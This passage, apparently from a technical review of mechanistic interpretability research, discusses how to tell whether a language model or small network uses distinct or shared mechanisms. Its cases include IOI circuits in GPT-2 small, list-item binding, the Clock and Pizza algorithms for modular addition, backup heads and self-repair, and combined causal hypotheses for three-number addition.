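| Measure | Word frequency, Pythia-1.4b | Two rules, average of six models |
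|---|---|---|
| Overlap between searches on the same condition | 38.5% | 78.9% |
| Overlap between searches on different conditions | 36.6% | 21.1% |
| Transfer efficiency | 97.0% | −5.6% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A circuit for one rule was 57.7% accurate on the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50%. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate parts. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the tests would detect competing mechanisms that arise naturally in a language model.

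### Why many circuits pass the same tests

Several circuits or algorithms can pass the same tests, so passing doesn't single out one explanation. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how bad the problem is by studying networks small enough that they could test almost every explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

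They first listed every subset of the network that could be a circuit and ran each one alone. Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, but not both", or as "the first is true without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms compute different intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that might hold those values and found 159 matches, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. The matches included both algorithms.

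Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control may be enough for many purposes, but not for counting mechanisms. If 85 circuits explain the same behaviour on the same inputs, finding one circuit on ordinary inputs and another on the failing subset is not evidence of two mechanisms.

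Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar freedom in GPT-2 small. They used training to find circuits that do a task with every other edge set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. For IOI, this produced circuit A, with 1,158 edges, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both always preferred the correct name, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Across 20 searches, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 appeared in every circuit. Circuits from 20 searches without the penalty shared only 20 edges, so the penalty was not the main cause of the low overlap.

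How much the circuits overlap depends partly on how strict the search criterion is. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find IOI circuits that only had to give the right answer, the lowest overlap between any two was 6.4%. When they required circuits to match the full model's predictions across the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the different circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they removed circuit A and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges remained. Either B depends on the few edges it shares with A, or B works only when most of the model is switched off. B is not a spare mechanism that can take over from A in either case.

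They also found a circuit with only three edges that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer, then through L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which reduces the intact model's preference for the correct name. The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so its attention can't depend on the prompt's words. A plausible explanation is that the head lowers the logits of both names, and lowers the subject's more because the subject occurs twice. If so, the circuit solves the task by a method that the intact model doesn't rely on.

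### A criterion for distinct mechanisms

These cases suggest that a network uses distinct mechanisms for two groups of inputs if some intervention has predictably different effects on the groups, and if the parts that matter for one group cannot substitute for those that matter for the other.

The word "predictably" matters because a language model allows so many interventions that some will affect two groups differently by chance. The researcher should name the intervention and its expected effects, then test them on new inputs. The second condition prevents double counting. A network might contain two identical copying routes and use one for rare words and the other for common words. Removing one route would then affect only one group, but either route could replace the other, so the network would have one mechanism in two places.

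The trained control meets both conditions. Removing attention heads damages one rule but not the other, and neither rule's circuit can carry out the other rule. The frequency bands fail the second condition because edges found on one band work almost as well on the rest. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B do not qualify either, because they handle the same prompts and nothing links either circuit to a particular group of them.

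The criterion is designed for inputs that a researcher can separate into groups. It is harder to apply when mechanisms combine on a single input. For example, language models combine three mechanisms to retrieve an entity from a list, and small networks can use the Clock and Pizza algorithms together to add numbers.

### IOI prompts with the names in either order

The strongest candidate for a second IOI mechanism comes from the prompt-by-prompt circuits in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. The tracing method starts from a head that attends from one position to another and asks what caused it to look there. Before the softmax step that turns scores into attention weights, the head's score for the two positions is

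$$\text{score} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream at the attending and attended positions. The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ and the strengths $\sigma_k$ come from the head's weights. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The method removes the most influential signals in turn until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote them.

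In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. Changes in wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered mainly by wording.

In GPT-2 small, both clusters use L9H9, one of the name movers. They differ causally in the signals that direct this head's attention from the end of the prompt, which point in partly opposite directions. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads tag "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and L9H9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

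This evidence goes further than a comparison of edges because the method identifies signals that L9H9 needs to attend to the name. The descriptions are less certain. A language model wrote and judged them, and the researchers call them "suggestive but not conclusive". Removing selected signals often changed IOI performance, but the researchers did not report whether removing the second-item signal affects only one name order.

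The claim therefore doesn't yet meet the criterion. As Makou and colleagues note, the study did not test whether circuits transfer between formats. Transferring whole edges might not be enough to test the claim, because an edge can carry either kind of signal. A better test would remove only the second-item signal. If the account is right, L9H9 should stop finding the name when the indirect object comes second and be unaffected when it comes first. Researchers could then supply each format's signals in the other format and check whether L9H9 still finds the right name.

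Chen and colleagues found indirect evidence when they banned the edges of their three-edge circuit and searched again. They found no single circuit that handled both name orders with more than 80% accuracy. When they searched on each order separately, they again found sparse circuits that worked well. Those circuits presumably don't work well on the other order, since one that did would have solved the combined task.

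But the failure to transfer may simply reflect a shortcut created by splitting the dataset, rather than two ways in which GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. When the names always come in the same order, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit can succeed by copying whichever name is in that place, without detecting which name is repeated.

### Addition problems of different lengths

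Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks how much a model's circuit changes between parts of a task. Sun gives every edge $e$ a score instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\text{without } e}(x),\, y) - L(M(x),\, y)\right]$$

Here $L$ is a measure of performance, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $y$ is the correct answer, so the score is the average change in $L$ when edge $e$ is ablated. Sun then ranks the edges for each part of the task and correlates the rankings. A circuit is stable if the correlations stay high.

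Sun applied this to Google's Gemma 2 2B on sums of two numbers, each between one and eight digits long, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. When Sun linked combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five families, including sums with a longer first number, a longer second number and numbers of equal length. The model was usually more accurate when the first number was longer, and swapping the two numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20 points. Sun takes this as evidence that Gemma doesn't treat addition as commutative.

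The accuracy gap is real, but it doesn't show that the families are separate mechanisms. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations belong to one family, so the number of families depends on the threshold the researcher chooses. A single procedure could also produce the gap if it were less reliable when the second number is longer. Sun acknowledges that different circuits may implement the same procedure, but argues that a model with fewer duplicate mechanisms is preferable anyway. To meet the criterion, a researcher would have to ablate the edges that matter most when the first number is longer and show that the model still correctly adds pairs in which the second number is longer.

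A circuit should sometimes change with the input. When an expression contains "and", brackets can change the answer, and the ranking of edges in Microsoft's phi-1.5 differed when brackets were present. The ranking also differed for expressions such as "not (True)", which have no other operators and where brackets never change the answer. Accuracy fell by 40% on these bracketed expressions but held up better on those with "and". A change in the ranking is therefore a reason to investigate a model's behaviour on a group of inputs, but it doesn't measure how many mechanisms the model has.

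### How finely the parts are divided

Whether two mechanisms pass the criterion also depends on the size of the parts researchers compare. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits in five language models for six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions. They then removed each task's circuit and measured the damage to performance on all six tasks.

When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. That figure is for circuits found with EAP-IG; a second search method gave 5.4 points. By this test, naming an indirect object and adding two numbers would barely count as different mechanisms. The difference was probably small because circuits for different tasks consisted largely of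 the same MLP layers.

When circuits were made up of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. But these circuits varied greatly between prompts. With EAP-IG, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of only 3.9% of each prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for whole components. Two small groups of prompts could therefore easily have different neurons in their circuits even if they used the same mechanism.

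The choice of search method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani found that two methods applied to the same task gave component circuits with an average overlap of 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Researchers who compare a failing subset with ordinary inputs should therefore use the same search method on both, and repeat it within each group to measure how much circuits vary when the inputs are alike. Even if whole components transfer between the groups, the neurons or signals inside them may differ.

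## Mechanisms that share one task

A network can use several mechanisms for the same task, and they can share the work in three ways.

- Divided mechanisms each handle their own group of inputs, like the copying rule and the memorized table in the small transformers that Makou and colleagues trained.
- Additive mechanisms all contribute to the output on every input, though the size of each contribution can vary.
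- Backup mechanisms contribute only when another mechanism stops working.

A researcher who has found only one of the mechanisms will see different things in each case.

| Arrangement | Inputs on which the known mechanism works alone | Effect of removing it from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | Its own group | The network fails on that group |
| Additive | Those where its contribution is strong | The network fails where the other contributions are weak |
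| Main mechanism with a backup | Most of them | Little changes |

Divided and additive mechanisms are easy to confuse because either kind works on some inputs and fails on others when researchers run it alone. Finding inputs where a mechanism fails is therefore not enough to show that the network switches to another mechanism for them.

### Finding one item in a list

Language models often have to keep track of which things in a text belong together. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Earlier studies concluded that models do this by position, working out that "pie" is in the second clause and then retrieving the name from that clause. The best evidence for this account came from lists of two or three pairs, and it was already a poor fit for lists of seven.

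Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and compared three mechanisms. Each one brings different information to the end of the prompt:

- The positional mechanism brings the clause's place in the list.
- The lexical mechanism brings the word in the question, and the model then looks for the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism brings a pointer to the answer itself.

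Models need something like the reflexive mechanism because attention only runs backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can store a record of "Tim", so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for that record. The position of "Tim" can't store a record of "tea", which comes later, so to answer "Who loves tea?" the model instead stores a pointer to "Tim" at "tea". It then copies this pointer to the word "tea" in the question, and from there to the end of the prompt.

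On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with an interchange intervention between two prompts like these:

| Prompt | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Clause 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

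They took the residual stream at the last token of the counterfactual prompt and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. The model should then output "jam" if the stream carries "second clause", "ale" if it carries "Ann", and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie". If the stream carries nothing relevant, the output should still be "tea".

The intervention might simply have copied a finished answer, because "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the intervention with a counterfactual answer, such as "cod", that did not occur in the original prompt. The model did not give that answer when they intervened at the usual layer, but it did when they intervened one layer later. The stream at the usual layer therefore held a pointer, which only works if the prompt contains the word it points to.

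### Why position fails in the middle

With 20 clauses in the list, the positional signal almost completely determined Gemma 2 2B's answer when the signal pointed to the beginning or end. When it pointed to the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the one it pointed to, so the signal was imprecise but still had an effect.

The positional hypothesis therefore fails for items in the middle of the list, and the failure gets worse as the list gets longer. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 20 clauses, the effect of position on middle items declined steadily. Lists of two or three pairs have almost no middle, which explains why earlier tests on such lists supported the hypothesis.

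The other two mechanisms handle the remaining cases. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its clause, and the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. Both contributed when the answer was in between. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the clauses to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score for the candidate answer in clause $i$ is

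$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on clause $i_P$. Its width $\sigma$ depends on $i_P$ and is greatest towards the middle of the list. Each $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each support exactly one clause. The weights $w$ and the parameters of $\sigma$ come from fitting the formula to data.

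Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 interventions for each of the $20^3 = 8{,}000$ combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ and averaged the model's answer probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on part of the rest. The score is 1 when the predicted and actual distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The figures below are averaged over the three positions the answer can have in its clause.

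| Mechanisms in the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| All three, with blurred position | 0.95 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.85 |
| Position alone, blurred | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| None (equal probability for every clause) | 0.50 |
| Position alone, exact | 0.44 |

Exact position does worse than a uniform guess because it gives no probability to any other clause, even an adjacent one. Position still matters, since blurring it alone raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76. Adding the other two mechanisms without blurring raises it to 0.85. The original account therefore made position too precise and left out two mechanisms.

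The 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts average probabilities when the three mechanisms point to different clauses. It is less informative about single prompts. The formula also omits some interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

The evidence fits additive mechanisms better than divided ones, in which the model would use position at the ends and words in the middle. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the lexical or reflexive signal point to a word that was absent from the prompt, the model relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the clause that position indicated. The positional mechanism had been active all along, and the sharper signals had been correcting it.

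### Longer texts and other ways of encoding position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the mix of mechanisms holds in longer text by putting filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses. The mix barely changed at first, even when the prompt became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, although its positional information was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list except for the first clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

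The weights in the formula also depend on the model's architecture. The models in that study use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer, which encodes word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on their position. Many newer models treat position differently in different layers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the same kind of intervention on 22 models and calculated the ratio

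$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L + R}$$

where $P$, $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of answers that match the positional, lexical and reflexive predictions. All 13 models with standard RoPE had a ratio of at least 0.59, and all nine hybrid models had a ratio of at most 0.53.

Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in every standard model but in none of the hybrids. However, a ratio of 0.59 means position accounted for only 37% of the answers that matched one of the mechanisms. It accounted for 65% in the most positional model, Qwen2.5 72B, and 22% in the least positional, Gemma 4 2B.

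These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three models with 665 million parameters and the same training setup. The model with standard RoPE had a ratio of 0.30. The second model, in which half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, had a ratio of 0.40. The third had the same local layers but no RoPE in the other layers, and its ratio was 0.14. This is better evidence that the encoding causes the shift, although all three models were already mostly lexical on the task. A simple classifier could identify an item's place in the list from the first model's activations 94.8% of the time, but only 82.7% of the time from the third model's. It could identify the word paired with the item about 99% of the time from either.

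The two architectures also fail on different inputs. When asked to return every value stored under one key, the third model scored 80.8% and the standard one 35.0%. When asked to pick one key from four that shared two of their four words, the third model scored 57.4% and the standard one 84.6%. A model that searches by words would plausibly confuse similar keys, as Enouen and Galhotra argue. But they compared whole architectures and did not change the mechanisms within one model, so some other effect of the encoding could be responsible.

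### Adding numbers on a circle

In small networks that learn modular addition, researchers can calculate which inputs a mechanism handles badly. Modular addition works like a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so $10 + 3 = 1$ modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo $p = 59$.

The networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi f a/p$, where the frequency $f$ is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to 58 go round the circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two algorithms that use such a circle.

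The Clock algorithm adds the angles of $a$ and $b$. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply numbers, which attention makes possible.

The Pizza algorithm needs no multiplication:

1. It takes the midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$, which lies inside the circle.
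2. The direction of the midpoint from the centre is half the sum of the two angles, or exactly opposite to it.
3. The MLP layer doubles this angle, which gives the angle of the sum and removes the ambiguity about direction.

The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi f (a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

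Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so. For $a - b = 29$ and $f = 1$, the factor is $|\cos(29\pi/59)| \approx 0.03$, so the correct answer barely stands out. At $f = 2$, the factor is $|\cos(58\pi/59)| \approx 0.999$.

| $a-b$ | Factor at $f=1$ | Factor at $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |

A network that adds the logits from both circles can answer well in all three rows, because each copy of the algorithm works well on the inputs where the other is weak.

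When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of $a - b$. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. One equation describes the pairs on which the isolated circle fails, but the complete network makes no errors. It uses every circle on every pair and adds the results, rather than switching to another circle for difficult pairs.

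### A Pizza network with Clock-like outputs

The Pizza networks also contained a second set of circles, each at twice the frequency of a main circle. Each of these supports the same output pattern as its main circle, so it isn't just the Pizza algorithm run again at another frequency. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found the same doubling inside individual neurons. In about 84% of neurons across 151 networks, the second strongest frequency was twice the strongest.

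They worked out what the doubled frequency contributes. Let $\theta = \pi f(a-b)/p$. The main frequency multiplies the output pattern by $|\cos\theta|$, and the doubled one adds a multiple of $-\cos 2\theta$. Together they give

$$\big(|\cos\theta| - r\cos 2\theta\big)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f (a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

for some positive $r$. For nearly opposite numbers, $|\cos\theta|$ is close to 0 but $-\cos 2\theta$ is close to 1, so the correct answer gets support just where the main term provides least. When $a$ and $b$ are equal, the second term slightly reduces a signal that was already strong. If $r$ were 0.42, for example, the whole bracket would stay between 0.42 and 0.72, while $|\cos\theta|$ ranges from 0 to 1.

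The outputs then depend much less on $a - b$, so they resemble those of a Clock network. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, so someone who looked only at the outputs would have wrongly concluded that the network used the Clock algorithm. When they isolated the part of the MLP that does the main computation, the Pizza formula explained 99%.

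Zhong and colleagues had concluded that the doubled circles matter little to the predictions, since the network was only 16.7% accurate with those circles alone. The two findings are compatible, because a small contribution can even out the logits while rarely changing which one is highest.

### Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of a more general algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

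In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are close together on that frequency's circle. Different frequencies produce different groups, and only the correct answer belongs to all of them. They prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log p$ is enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the rest. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically.

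In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the neurons of one frequency formed the same flat disc of midpoints, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

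This is strong evidence against the original description of how the Clock network represents its inputs, but the two networks still behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the supposed Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on $a - b$, whereas the Pizza network failed completely at particular values of $a - b$. The general algorithm explains why both networks need several frequencies, but researchers still need the more detailed description to predict which pairs of numbers an isolated circle will get wrong.

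### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and some appear to perform it with hundreds of small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough for high faithfulness.

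Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the operands is even or falls within a certain range. None of them determines the answer alone, but many of them each raise the logit of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

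An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule. It accepted a rule if the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that most activated the neuron, so many of these matches probably have exceptions.

When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, the model's accuracy on prompts where that rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. The model therefore uses the rule where it applies but can often answer correctly without it, so the rules don't divide the prompts between them. Removing neurons from several of the rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number from rules that don't apply.

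The model's errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly, and found that, on average, more neurons had rules that applied to the incorrect ones. The total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those prompts, but this small difference doesn't identify a group of sums that the model will get wrong. They also searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly, so the circuit may miss the causes of errors, as the IOI circuit does.

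In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced two parallel paths that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Only 95 fits both the estimated range and the final digit. If this account is right, damaging the first path should produce errors that are multiples of ten, while damaging the second should produce errors of a few units.

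### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit appear to be true backups. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the model's preference for the correct name changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Removing the eight known backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

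Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of it, ablation understates the importance of both the main heads, as in the first IOI tests, and the backup heads, which contribute little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a component that never matters.

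Their solution is to measure each component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $S$ of main components:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is how much the model's predictions change when $u$ is ablated. A component that is irrelevant or matters equally in both conditions scores zero, while a dormant backup scores high.

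On IOI, this score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the score depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. When they removed the name movers but held the heads they had identified at their original outputs, the preference for the correct name dropped sharply. Those heads were therefore responsible for much of the repair.

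### Backups or counterweights

A component can also appear to repair the model without switching on. For example, when researchers remove the name movers, the copy-suppression head L10H7 appears to compensate because it has less to suppress.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They don't just delete the main signal but vary its strength, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes between the two possible answers, and at $-1$ it is reversed. They claim that the contribution of a later component $r$ follows a straight line:

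$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The term $\text{own}_r$ is what the component contributes without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$. The component's contribution then rises by 1.5, from $-1$ in the intact model to $+0.5$ after the ablation, although it follows the same rule in both cases. A true backup's contribution would stay roughly constant as the signal weakened, and the backup would start to contribute only when the signal fell below some threshold.

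Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four language models. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the strength of the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines they fitted to the contributions at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

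These results cast doubt on many supposed backups, but they don't rule out real ones. Three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the rule. Ahmad and colleagues considered only components of the four language models whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They also acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well as a straight line.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports evidence of both effects in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more and copy suppression fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the increase, so the backup heads must also respond to the loss indirectly.

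A true backup may never act on an ordinary prompt, in which case an explanation of ordinary behaviour can leave it out. But a counterweight acts on every prompt, and its effect varies with the strength of the main signal, so leaving it out makes the explanation wrong by different amounts on different inputs. Deleting the main component once doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight, but a researcher can do so by weakening that component in several small steps and checking whether the other components respond from the first step or only after a threshold.

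## Hypotheses that state their own conditions

When a hypothesis fails on some inputs, researchers can rewrite it to state which inputs it covers. "The network does A" becomes "the network does A on these inputs and B on those, and we make no claim about the rest". The new version is more accurate but covers fewer inputs. However, a researcher who can choose exceptions freely can make almost any hypothesis look accurate.

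*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) presents a way to build such hypotheses and measure the strength of their claims.

### Adding three numbers

They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it perfectly completed prompts of the form "X + Y + Z =", where X, Y and Z are each between 1 and 10. At a given layer, the network might still hold three separate numbers, or it might already have added two of them or all three. Each possibility is a hypothesis about an intermediate value, P.

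Interchange interventions can distinguish these hypotheses because the hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the researcher replaces P with its value from 3 + 5 + 1.

| What P is | Value from the second input | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Z | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| X + Y | 8 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| Y + Z | 6 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| X + Z | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
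| X + Y + Z | 9 | 9 |

The network may spread P over many neurons, so Pîslar and colleagues located it with distributed alignment search. This method learns a rotation of a layer's activations into new coordinates, then swaps only some of those coordinates (64, 128 or 256 in these experiments). Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after the swaps match the hypothesis as often as possible. The researchers ran a separate search for every hypothesis at every layer.

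Up to layer 4, the searches found X, Y and Z as separate values with high accuracy. By layer 11, they found only the total. In the layers between, the partial sums had intermediate accuracy. X + Y had the highest accuracy of the three pairs, probably because the network has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

The total scored 100% at every layer, but this is weak evidence of how the network adds. Swapping the total also swaps everything that determines the answer, so the test succeeds whatever steps the network takes. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model and use it for the inputs about which they make no claim.

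A score of 70% for one of the other hypotheses is hard to interpret, because the hypothesis might be right on most inputs and wrong on a particular group, or misleading throughout. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis never failed, but a single failed swap disqualified a set.

### Combining hypotheses

Pîslar and colleagues instead divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own hypothesis. They illustrate this with a division by the size of X:

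$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3 \\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6 \end{cases}$$

Here $P_{XY}$ is the sum of X and Y, and so on. For any given input, all but one of these intermediate values are empty. The third line is the trivial model, so it makes no claim about the steps, including whether the network adds all three numbers at once.

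The strength of a combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that it does not leave to the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

In the illustration, X is greater than 6 for 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 0.6. Assigning every input to the trivial model would give perfect faithfulness but a strength of zero. Assigning every input to X + Y would give a strength of 1, but many predictions would be wrong.

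In the real experiments, an algorithm chooses the groups:

1. For each hypothesis, it swaps P between every pair of inputs, in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both answers match the prediction, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. It ranks the inputs by how well they score when paired with the others.
3. It adds inputs to a group in that order, as long as the group's average pair score stays at or above a chosen threshold.
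4. It gives the largest group to the hypothesis that produced it, then repeats the process with the inputs that are left.
5. When no hypothesis can reach the threshold on any more inputs, the rest go to the trivial model.

The average pair score is the interchange intervention accuracy within the group, so the threshold sets the minimum faithfulness and the algorithm searches for the highest strength. Testing one hypothesis on 1,000 inputs takes 999,000 swaps, two for each of the 499,500 pairs.

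### Where combining helps

At layer 7, with thresholds between 0.9 and 1, the combined hypotheses covered more inputs than the single hypotheses they contained. For example, Z combined with Y + Z covered more than either alone, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At a threshold of 0.8, the single hypotheses did as well as the combinations.

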